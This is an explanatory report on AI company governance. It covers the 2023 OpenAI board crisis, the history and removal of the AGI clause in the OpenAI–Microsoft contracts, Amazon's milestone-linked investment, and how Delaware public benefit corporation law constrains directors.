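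Toner had similarly written at the time that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors did not want to slow OpenAI's work. At the trial, Murati's recorded testimony supported the complaint about trust. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

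Still, trust and safety are hard to separate completely. Murati also testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal review body (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Directors can hardly supervise safety if they cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews, and they may lose the ability to prevent commercial misuse well before a case reaches them.

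Aprill and colleagues, writing before the review was complete, defended the directors. They argued that if Altman's lack of openness kept the directors from checking whether he was serving the charity's purpose, then they were doing their job when they acted, whether or not their assessment of him was right. They objected that public discussion treated Altman, rather than the charity, as the central figure. They attributed the outcome to Altman having become so powerful, both inside OpenAI and across the technology industry, that he, rather than the board, ran the organization.

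### Why legal authority was not enough

The board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, and no court overturned its decision to do so. But the charity's legal rights covered entities, contracts and job titles, while the value of the business lay largely in employees who could resign and computers that Microsoft owned.

An employee who threatens to quit alone risks a lot for little effect. Microsoft's offer let nearly everyone move together instead, under the same leader, to a company that already ran OpenAI's computing and had rights to its technology. Each new signature also made staying riskier, since OpenAI and its shares would be worth little without most of its researchers. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage.

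Microsoft also had leverage because it supplied OpenAI's computing power. Earlier in 2023, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. Trial coverage gives no sign that Microsoft threatened to do this, and it had little need to, because its job offer already showed that OpenAI's staff could continue their work without OpenAI.

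The board also gave people little reason to take its side. Nadella testified that the explanation he got "just didn't sort of suffice", given Microsoft's deep involvement with OpenAI, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. He called the affair "amateur city" and suspected that jealousy or miscommunication had caused it. Employees who had no evidence of wrongdoing could see that their company was in danger, and many also stood to lose a lot of money.

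The directors' duty to the mission did not give them a clear reason to hold out either. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they considered how best to serve the mission. If the staff left, the charity would still control OpenAI's legal entities, but the former employees would be building AGI at Microsoft, an ordinary company that no charity controlled. A conscientious director might well conclude that it was better for humanity to weaken the nonprofit and keep OpenAI's staff under it than to stand on principle and lose them. So the threat to leave could persuade even directors who cared only about the mission, and the more they believed that control of OpenAI mattered, the more they had to lose by refusing.

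### Staff and suppliers as "superstakeholders"

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws a general argument about AI companies from this episode. It starts from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift", the process by which public companies lose their social commitments. If a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more, a shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because one small holding hardly affects the result and the shareholder doesn't feel responsible for it. Managers who foresee such bids make the company pollute more themselves to keep control. They may do the same without any bidder if they believe the law requires them to maximize shareholder value. The remedies Hart and Zingales discuss, including shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations, all take power away from ordinary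 shareholders.

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted remedies of this kind, but they were private companies at the time and had no dispersed shareholders who might sell to a hostile bidder. The chapter instead sees the danger in "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something essential to the company. Ordinary investors want profit but cannot stop the work. Employees who receive only a salary can stop working, but they usually prefer a stable company because they suffer if it fails and gain little if it does spectacularly well. Equity makes such employees as willing to take risks as investors are. AI researchers also have little fear of unemployment to make them cautious.

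Companies have little choice but to create superstakeholders. A young company rarely has enough cash to pay scarce researchers or a cloud provider what they could demand, so it offers them shares. OpenAI strictly limited its directors' financial stakes but gave stakes to almost everyone the directors depended on. The chapter concludes that AI companies may have "solved for the wrong variable" by shielding their boards from shareholders.

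The theory explains the outcome in November 2023 better than it explains people's motives, and the chapter's account of what happened is explicitly speculative. The staff had a large financial interest in Altman's return. But they might also have admired him, distrusted the directors or wanted to keep working together, and any of these motives would have produced the same letter. Aprill and colleagues write only that the letter might have meant more if its signers had not been waiting to cash in. A better test would compare OpenAI with a similar laboratory whose staff had salaries and no shares, but no such laboratory has gone through a similar crisis.

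Staff don't always side with management, either. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) reports on an internal dispute in which OpenAI's employees got their way against Brockman. Their power to leave or protest can therefore constrain the people running the company as well as the board above them. But this power doesn't reliably protect the public, because nobody can require employees to use it for the mission, and their shares give them a reason not to when the mission would cost the company money.

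The chapter proposes remedies that change how companies pay people. A company could grant employees more shares if it meets safety goals over a set period, typically three years, and fewer if accidents occur. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from the mission would be a poor choice. Some dangers might also appear long after the three years. The company could instead pay staff and suppliers in cash raised through unusual kinds of debt. It would not have to repay some bonds if it met its social goals. Other debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Few investors are likely to buy such debt in the amounts that AI companies need.

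### Whether a better board would have prevailed

Many people blamed the board's conduct more than its position. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs* argues that the directors failed to anticipate how much power employees would have if they threatened to leave, and predicts that similar partnerships between charities and companies will continue. The directors could have prepared a detailed explanation, chosen an interim chief executive who supported the decision, spoken to Microsoft in advance or waited until the share sale was over.

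Better communication would probably have helped with the wider staff and with Nadella. It is less likely to have changed the minds of Murati and Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman firsthand and signed the letter anyway. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, which suggests that she was moved more by fear for the company than by doubt about the board's complaints. Toner, by contrast, testified that Murati was watching which way the wind was blowing without realizing that she was the wind. If Toner is right, the board might have won by securing Murati's support before it acted. But a board that can exercise control only when the chief technology officer agrees has much less power than OpenAI's documents described.

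European companies offer some evidence that nonprofit control can work if it is designed better. Nonprofit foundations have long controlled Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex (Eldar and Orberg 2025, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*). Research reviewed in the Harvard chapter finds that foundation-owned firms are relatively profitable. They seem to do well when foundation directors keep some distance from management but also think of themselves as owners. In 2023, half of OpenAI's board members were executives and half were outsiders who were not involved in the company's daily work, so the board had neither much distance from management nor much of an owner's knowledge of the business.

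But those companies sell medicines, furniture, beer and watches, and have long had their own earnings. OpenAI needed billions of dollars in outside funding, got most of its computing from one partner and employed people whom that partner was eager to hire. A foundation that owns a controlling stake in a profitable company is also in a stronger position than a charity that manages a business financed largely by others and is the last to receive its profits.

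Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose requiring AI startups to maintain a board committee on security and safety. Such a committee could give directors better information and a clearer record to defend in public, but it would not provide another supplier of computing power or stop the company's researchers from resigning.

Strengthening the board also carries risk. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so if neither staff nor investors could resist the board, its mistakes would be hard to correct. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, warn that self-appointed guardians of a company's mission can harm its investors and also defeat the mission.

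Better preparation might have given the directors more time and perhaps a compromise that kept more of them on the board. To be confident of winning, they would have needed changes mostly outside board design, such as a second source of computing power and staff whose wealth did not depend on the next share sale. OpenAI would have had to arrange these years earlier, which would probably have slowed its growth.

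Aprill and colleagues thought the danger after Altman's return was that profit would gradually displace the mission. They presumed the new directors would be friendlier to him and to the employees' interests than those who had left, and they saw no simple measure, such as a required yearly payment to the charity, that would reveal when this had begun. But the new board inherited the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's contractual rights depended on that decision.

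## The AGI clause in the contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft

The board's power to declare AGI mattered because, under its contracts with OpenAI, Microsoft paid for commercial rights to the technology OpenAI built before AGI, but not to AGI itself. The two companies rewrote these terms in 2023 and 2025 and removed them in April 2026.

### The 2019 contract

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI needed revenue but did not want to become a product company. It chose to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" and let Microsoft sell them, according to the announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

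The contract stayed confidential for almost seven years, until it became an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's definition is almost identical but uses the plural "systems". On a strict reading, a collection of specialized programs that together outperformed humans at most jobs might count as AGI under the Charter but not under the contract.

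OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI. Musk's 2024 complaint, reprinted by HackerNoon, alleges that Microsoft's license covered all "pre-AGI" technologies and left that decision to the board. A complaint gives only one side's version, but this part fits Altman's 2023 Senate testimony that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison writes that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, likewise writes that Microsoft would have lost its rights to the technology. But a license for "pre-AGI technologies" could also mean that Microsoft kept the older models and could have gone on using them to run Copilot, its AI assistant. On either reading, Microsoft would have had no right to AGI itself.

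The AGI clause was a serious risk for Microsoft. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire quotes him as saying that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and therefore wanted access to the intellectual property from the partnership. In an internal email in April 2022, he had written that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM built the early personal computer, but Microsoft supplied its software and ended up with the more valuable business. If OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft could suddenly have been in IBM's position.

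### The profit test of 2023

In 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, the companies also agreed on a different test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, which put those profits at about $100 billion.

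The $100 billion figure seems to come from the return caps, since the caps of $92 billion for Microsoft and about $10 billion for the first-round investors add up to slightly more than that. If the test followed the caps, it may have become harder to meet as Microsoft's cap rose.

The new test changed what the clause protected. The 2019 definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of who profits from it. Under the 2023 test, Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay OpenAI's early investors in full. An investor about to commit $10 billion would understandably ask for this, since otherwise OpenAI could take the money, declare AGI a year later and end Microsoft's rights.

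But a profit test can count a system as AGI when it isn't, or miss one that is. Large technology companies have earned $100 billion in a single year from phones or advertising, without AGI. A system could also outperform humans at most work and still earn little, because several rivals had built similar systems and prices had collapsed, or because the nonprofit wanted to give it away. In these cases Microsoft could argue that OpenAI had not reached AGI under the contract, and keep its rights to a system that plainly met the Charter's definition.

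The test also required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so somebody would have had to use judgment to forecast what a system could earn. In a complaint he filed after the 2023 agreement, Musk still named OpenAI's board as the judge.

### October 2025: a panel and fixed dates

OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for its recapitalization, and the two companies signed a new agreement at the same time. Under the main terms that OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

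Microsoft stood to lose much less than before. Until AGI, it kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud remained the only one to offer OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

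Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, would run through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. They would also cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the announcement does not explain. In 2019 only AGI was excluded from Microsoft's rights, but from October 2025 the company had a right to it for several years, and the panel's decision affected only related terms.

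The published terms define research to include the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, and models meant only for research or internal use. The definition excludes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the code that runs it, which together let Microsoft operate the model on its own computers. So if OpenAI built AGI and sold it to customers, Microsoft could run a copy until 2032. OpenAI could withhold AGI from Microsoft only by keeping it for internal use, in which case Microsoft's claim to it would end once the panel had verified AGI.

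Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that the earlier contracts had restricted this. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to a limit on computing power. OpenAI described the limit as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so it would have constrained later models more than existing ones.

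The panel was attractive because neither company would be judging its own case. But the announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, what definition they would apply or how long they could take. Those details could easily have decided the outcome. For example, a panel might reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on whether it used the Charter's definition or the $100 billion test.

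On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that none of the announcements changed the terms published in October 2025. They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they did not give the definition.

### April 2026: the end of the clause

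Two months later, the companies amended their agreement again. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's license to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. It will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit that is reportedly $38 billion. Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI.

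The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Field took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, as did Mary Jo Foley in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. There is no longer a trigger, so nobody has to decide whether OpenAI has met it. Field points out that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

### What would happen if OpenAI reached AGI in 2028

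Suppose that at the start of 2028 OpenAI's board declares a new system to be AGI by the Charter's definition, any panel required by the contract agrees, and OpenAI puts the system on sale.

| Contract | Microsoft keeps | Microsoft loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Perhaps its license to older models | Any right to the new system, and perhaps to the older models too |
| 2023, if the system could generate about $100 billion in profits | As in 2019 | As in 2019 |
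| 2023, if it could not | All its rights, including to the new system | Nothing |
| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | Rights to models and products through 2032, including the new system | Exclusivity, access to research, and its share of later revenue |
| April 2026 | A nonexclusive license through 2032, and revenue payments through 2030 or until they reach the limit | Nothing as a result of AGI |

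The table leaves out Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which is separate from these licenses. It also doesn't show what happens to OpenAI's research under the newest terms, because the April announcement covers only models and products.

The last two rows show that in April each company gave up its best outcome in exchange for protection against its worst. If AGI came in 2028, the October terms would have ended Microsoft's share of revenue at once, while the April terms let it collect for up to three more years. But if the panel verified AGI only in 2035, OpenAI would have owed payments for five years longer under the October terms, with no announced limit on the total. For the public, the change mattered only if AGI came early, and in that case it favored Microsoft.

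The larger change for the public came earlier, in October 2025. If OpenAI built AGI in 2028, its nonprofit board could have refused to let Microsoft use it under the 2019 contract, but every version since October 2025 would let Microsoft use the system for almost five years after OpenAI put it on the market.

### A trigger that nobody could measure

The Charter's definition of AGI is hard to apply. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages. Suppose that software could do every desk job better than people but no physical work, and that desk jobs made up 40 percent of hours worked and 55 percent of wages. The software would then count as AGI if measured by wages but not by hours. The definition also leaves open whether the system must beat an average worker or the best specialist, and whether it has to do the work in practice or only in tests.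 The answer might also change over time, since work that software does almost for free may no longer count as economically valuable.

This vagueness mattered more because the two companies' interests conflicted. On paper, OpenAI gained from an early declaration of AGI, which would free it from its obligations to Microsoft, while Microsoft gained from a late declaration or none. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the opacity of the agreement and the sums involved made it "almost inevitable" that the theoretical debate would become a contractual dispute.

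OpenAI also had strong reasons to delay declaring AGI. It depended on Microsoft's computers and wanted more of its money, and a declaration would have put both at risk. Musk's complaint suggested that OpenAI had already developed AGI, citing a project called Q* as an especially clear example, and objected that the board had made no such finding, which left Microsoft with full access. By then, Nadella had been commenting on candidates for the board that would make the decision. Observers could suspect the directors of declaring AGI too early to escape Microsoft or too late to please it, but the definition was too loose to prove either.

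The companies never went to court over the clause, and OpenAI never declared AGI. The clause still gave OpenAI some leverage, because Microsoft had to consider that OpenAI might invoke it. OpenAI appears to have traded that leverage away in stages. It accepted a test that favored investors when it wanted $10 billion in 2023, extended Microsoft's rights past AGI when it needed support for the recapitalization, and dropped the clause when it wanted to sell through other clouds. This is an inference from the timing, since the full negotiations are not public, but it fits what one would expect when a company holds a protection meant for the public and needs something from the other party.

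### What the clause left open

Even in its strongest form, the clause restricted only Microsoft. It did not stop OpenAI from selling AGI through ChatGPT, charging whatever it liked, or licensing the system to one of Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to use AGI for everyone's benefit, but the contract with Microsoft did not make that promise binding. A commercially minded board could have used the clause to keep the profits from AGI for OpenAI.

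The clause still had some use, because a board can hold back a dangerous system, or hand it to a public body, only if no business partner already has the right to run it. The writer Matt Levine described the clause working as intended in a 2023 hypothetical that Willison quotes. OpenAI's nonprofit board pays the investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running the company for humanity. Levine was joking, but his story shows that the clause was meant to leave a well-meaning board free to act. It could not ensure that the board had good intentions.

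Like the parties to any contract, Microsoft and OpenAI could also remove the clause without consulting the public it was meant to protect. They could have made it harder to remove, for example by requiring an outside trustee's consent. Microsoft would probably have demanded more in return for that in 2019, and OpenAI had few other offers. Nadella testified that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI.

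### The companies' case for removing it

The companies justified the April amendment by the need for certainty. OpenAI said in its announcement that the new terms were simpler and more predictable, which made it easier for both companies to build and run AI at scale while pursuing other opportunities.

There are good reasons to prefer fixed dates to terms that depend on AGI. Companies plan data centers years ahead, and Foley reports that Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders had reached $625 billion, of which 45 percent, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. A relationship of that size is awkward to run on terms that could change because a panel had decided a contested question about machine intelligence. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and buyers would want to know how long OpenAI had to share its revenue. Fixed dates also remove the incentive to declare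 AGI early or deny it late, which should make either company's future statements about AGI a little more believable.

Foley's colleagues at Directions on Microsoft, an analyst firm, also saw more ordinary commercial motives. Wes Miller thought the amendment might help with regulators worried about Microsoft locking customers in. He also saw it as an acknowledgment that neither company was clearly in the lead anymore. David Berry noted that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic.

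Still, certainty is a better reason to change the payments than to change the license. Revenue sharing is a matter between two companies, and a calendar date is a better trigger for ending it than AGI. The restriction on Microsoft's use of AGI had a public purpose, and the companies could have replaced its vague trigger with a clearer one. For instance, they could have let the nonprofit suspend the license for any model it judged too dangerous to sell, but the announced terms include no such right. The April announcement also omits the October 2025 promise of "appropriate safety guardrails", though the contract may still include it.

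A defender of the amendment could argue that a nonexclusive license reduces the danger that Microsoft alone will control AGI. If Amazon, Google and others can also sell OpenAI's models, no single cloud company controls access to them. This addresses the concern about concentrated power in the Charter, at least among OpenAI's partners. But it does so by widening commercial access, and the original clause was meant to let a nonprofit decide whether to allow such access at all.

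### Amazon's $35 billion

As the clause in Microsoft's contract neared its end, AGI reportedly came up in OpenAI's negotiations with Amazon, but with the opposite effect. In February 2026 The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first, and a further $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. The terms were still under negotiation at the time. The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed the report and noted that Reuters could not verify it.

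Amazon's filings confirm half of this, that a US listing was a trigger. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a quarterly report in which Amazon says it could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy them once OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The milestone is blacked out in the contract that Amazon filed, and the Amazon press release mentions only "certain conditions".

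It's unclear whether that milestone was AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But his remark doesn't rule out a payment that begins when AGI is reached, which is what The Information had described. According to 张's Chinese summary of its reporting, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the Financial Times later described the condition as a major breakthrough in AI technology. The milestone was therefore probably technical, and may have been AGI or something close to it.

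If The Information was right, the term reversed the purpose of the old clause. Under the 2019 contract, a commercial partner would lose access once OpenAI reached AGI, so that the nonprofit could decide what to do next. The new term would instead have required Amazon to invest another $35 billion at that point, in return for a larger stake. OpenAI would again have had a reason to declare AGI early, but this time to raise money for its business.

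Amazon would also have paid the original price per share, even if it bought after a listing, according to the description of the deal in the filing copied by Boardroom Alpha. If AGI had made OpenAI's shares five times as valuable, Amazon would have received stock worth $175 billion for its $35 billion. Amazon could buy at any time anyway, so the milestone only added a right for OpenAI to demand the money within five business days.

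Investors in young companies often make payments conditional on technical progress, and there is nothing improper about this. By 2026, OpenAI's contracts could treat AGI differently than before, as a possible condition for raising capital, much like a successful drug trial.

Amazon paid before the condition required it to. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Amazon's payment would not have been due until at least five business days after a public filing. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news item based on Amazon's accounts, reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion soon after. This left Amazon with about 5 percent of OpenAI, according to *Amazon Deepens AI Bet With $50 Billion OpenAI Investment* (Mwachia, 2026).

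The Financial Times reported that neither trigger had occurred, and that Amazon had agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over Amazon's cloud deal with OpenAI. The amendment that removed the AGI clause also cleared the way for $35 billion from a new investor. If Altman keeps to what he told CNBC, later partners will also keep their rights if OpenAI achieves AGI, and the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and the foundation that appoints them will decide whether to keep such a system off the market.

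## Public benefit corporations: the duty to weigh profit against purpose

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may keep a dangerous system off the market at their shareholders' expense, but the law does not require them to. Delaware created the form in 2013, and Anthropic and OpenAI Group use it. A PBC is still a for-profit company whose shareholders vote and share in the profits. It differs from an ordinary company in what its directors must consider and in how far the law protects them when they do.

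### What the statute requires

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders. The effect can be medical, scientific, technological or of many other kinds, so almost any useful product could qualify. A judge could check a promise to submit every AI model to outside testing far more easily than a promise to benefit humanity, but nothing stops an AI company from choosing wording closer to the broader promise.

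The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance its stated public benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects, but the statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the 2025 open letter to the attorneys general, objected to OpenAI's revised restructuring plan partly for this reason. The operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier commercial company put the mission above everything else, whereas PBC directors have no such primary duty unless the certificate of incorporation adds one.

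Directors also get strong protection. When a decision involves this balance, they satisfy their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition excludes very little because, as Nathan Cook (2026) wrote for Delaware's Court of Chancery in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, it amounts to a test for waste, which a board commits only if the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives.

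Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a director with $1 billion in shares can vote on whether to release a profitable model and still count as "disinterested." OpenAI's 2019 rules on directors' financial stakes were stricter.

Directors who have no conflict of interest will probably not owe damages even if they neglect altogether to balance profit against purpose. Delaware companies customarily adopt a clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under the statute, these directors' failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's certificate provides otherwise.

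At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement includes the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so an AI company could measure how many people use its products and leave out how often it postponed a release for safety reasons. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although its certificate or bylaws can require both.

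### Who can sue

Only stockholders who own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the duty to weigh profit against purpose. In a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million are also enough, even if they are less than 2 percent of the total.

For a large AI company, a 2 percent stake is worth far more than $2 million. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by March 2026, 2 percent of the company was worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, an investor would need about 24,100 shares to reach $2 million. A well-funded advocacy group could buy that many, so a stock market listing makes the duty somewhat easier to enforce, but it also exposes the company to more investors who want profit.

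Members of the public cannot sue a company for failing to pursue its stated public benefit. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If a company promises to develop AI for the good of humanity and then neglects safety, a person harmed by its model might have a claim under some other law, but not for breach of the promise. Stockholders have to bring that case, and they would spend their own money on a lawsuit that might reduce the value of their shares.

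### A decision with two lawful answers

Suppose a PBC has built a model that could help criminals attack hospitals and power grids. If it releases the model now, it will earn $2 billion more than if it first spends six months on safeguards. An attack using the model would cause $300 billion in damage. The company would pay $50 billion of that, and other people would bear the other $250 billion. For simplicity, assume the safeguards would remove the risk. The best choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much weight the directors give to harm outside the company.

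| Chance of an accident | Shareholders' expected gain from releasing now | Expected harm to others | Delay is better if a dollar of harm to others counts for more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $1.75 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.40 to shareholders |
| 1% | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 60 cents to shareholders |
| 2% | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20 cents to shareholders |

Before voting, the directors read the test results, hear from outside security experts and ask how a delay would hurt customers. One director leaves the room because her bonus depends on the release date. The others agree that the risk is about 1 percent, though they know the estimate is rough.

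The directors could delay the release, because the $2.5 billion in expected harm to others exceeds the $1.5 billion gain and the company's stated purpose is safe AI. They could also release the model, because the $1.5 billion would pay for more safety research and the model would help defenders find weaknesses. Either decision is informed and disinterested, and a sensible person might approve it, so a stockholder who sued would very likely lose. The board would be at legal risk if it ignored the test results or let the director with the bonus vote, whichever decision it made.

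If the chance of an accident were above 4 percent, the company's own expected losses would exceed the $2 billion, and a board that cared only about stockholders should delay as well. Below 4 percent, an ordinary board would have to justify the delay as good for stockholders in the long run. Cook writes that directors of traditional corporations may consider other groups only as a means of benefiting stockholders. A PBC board can say openly that it gave up profit to protect other people.

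### Legal cover for restraint

Defenders of PBCs think this permission matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, an ordinary board that sells control must seek the best price for its stockholders. Suppose one bidder offers $110 billion for an AI company and plans to disband its safety team, while another offers $100 billion and would keep it. An ordinary board that had decided to sell would have to take the higher bid. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, described this rule in a passage that Cook quotes: "Dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered". He argued in a 2014 article that the PBC statute frees directors from it.

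Delaware had no direct case law on the subject until July 29, 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends money to international students. In January 2025 it urgently needed cash to meet the terms of its loans. Two investment funds that owned about a quarter of its stock offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert nearly $109 million of debt MPower owed them into shares, at a small fraction of the price in the company's last funding round. This would raise their holding to nearly 85 percent.

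The board appointed a committee of three independent directors to consider the offer. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser and looked for other bidders. Stockholders who together owned more than half the company objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. Some of the stockholders then sued, alleging among other things that the adviser had failed to approach obvious investors.

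Cook dismissed the case. He agreed with Strine that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because such a duty would conflict with their duty to balance. He left open whether courts should examine a sale of control more strictly than other decisions. The stockholders would have lost either way, since they conceded that the directors were independent and challenged only the search for a better price. They had not alleged in their complaint that the committee ignored students or the company's purpose, and they had not used their right to inspect the company's records to find out.

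The ruling supports the defenders' reading of the law. Simmerman and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude that a PBC board that follows a sound process should have "significant protection and flexibility". But the ruling protected directors who had agreed to give two lenders control over the objections of most other owners, and nobody established whether the deal was good for students. The claim that the lenders had helped the directors breach their duties also failed. An AI company that ran short of money could hand control to a cloud provider in much the same way, and its directors could rely on the same protection.

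Cook reasoned in the opinion that, if the stricter review applied, directors would have to make reasonable efforts to inform themselves about all three interests. A stockholder who could show from company records that an AI company's board sold control without asking about the risks to outsiders would therefore have a better argument than MPower's investors did.

Shareholders who lose in court can still vote the directors out, so a PBC board can resist them for long only if someone other than those shareholders chooses most of its members, as at Anthropic and OpenAI Group. The statute would not have helped OpenAI's directors in November 2023 either, because they yielded to pressure from employees and Microsoft rather than a court.

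### Whether benefit corporations behave differently

*The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) describes a debate between people who see the public benefit corporation as a framework for a better capitalism and critics who see it as "a thin disguise" for ordinary profit seeking. Evidence about how these companies behave is scarce, partly because few of them are publicly traded.

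*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) provides the most useful comparison. It identifies 19 PBCs whose shares traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding those that had listed through shell companies. Dammann matched each with 20 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been listed for equally long, and compared their charters and other features. The PBCs' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary companies. However, 16 of the 19 had obtained certification for themselves or their subsidiaries from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance.

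With only 19 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. ESG scores are also a poor guide to how a board would act if safety and a large profit conflicted. The result counts against the idea that the legal form alone makes companies visibly more responsible, but it can't show whether the form has helped a few boards resist pressure at important moments.

### Leaving the form

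A company can stop being a PBC by amending its certificate. Delaware once required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares, so holders of just over a third could block the change. In 2020 it lowered the requirement to a majority, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one. A majority can also approve a merger that turns PBC shares into ordinary ones, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). Opponents now need half the shares to block either the amendment or the merger.

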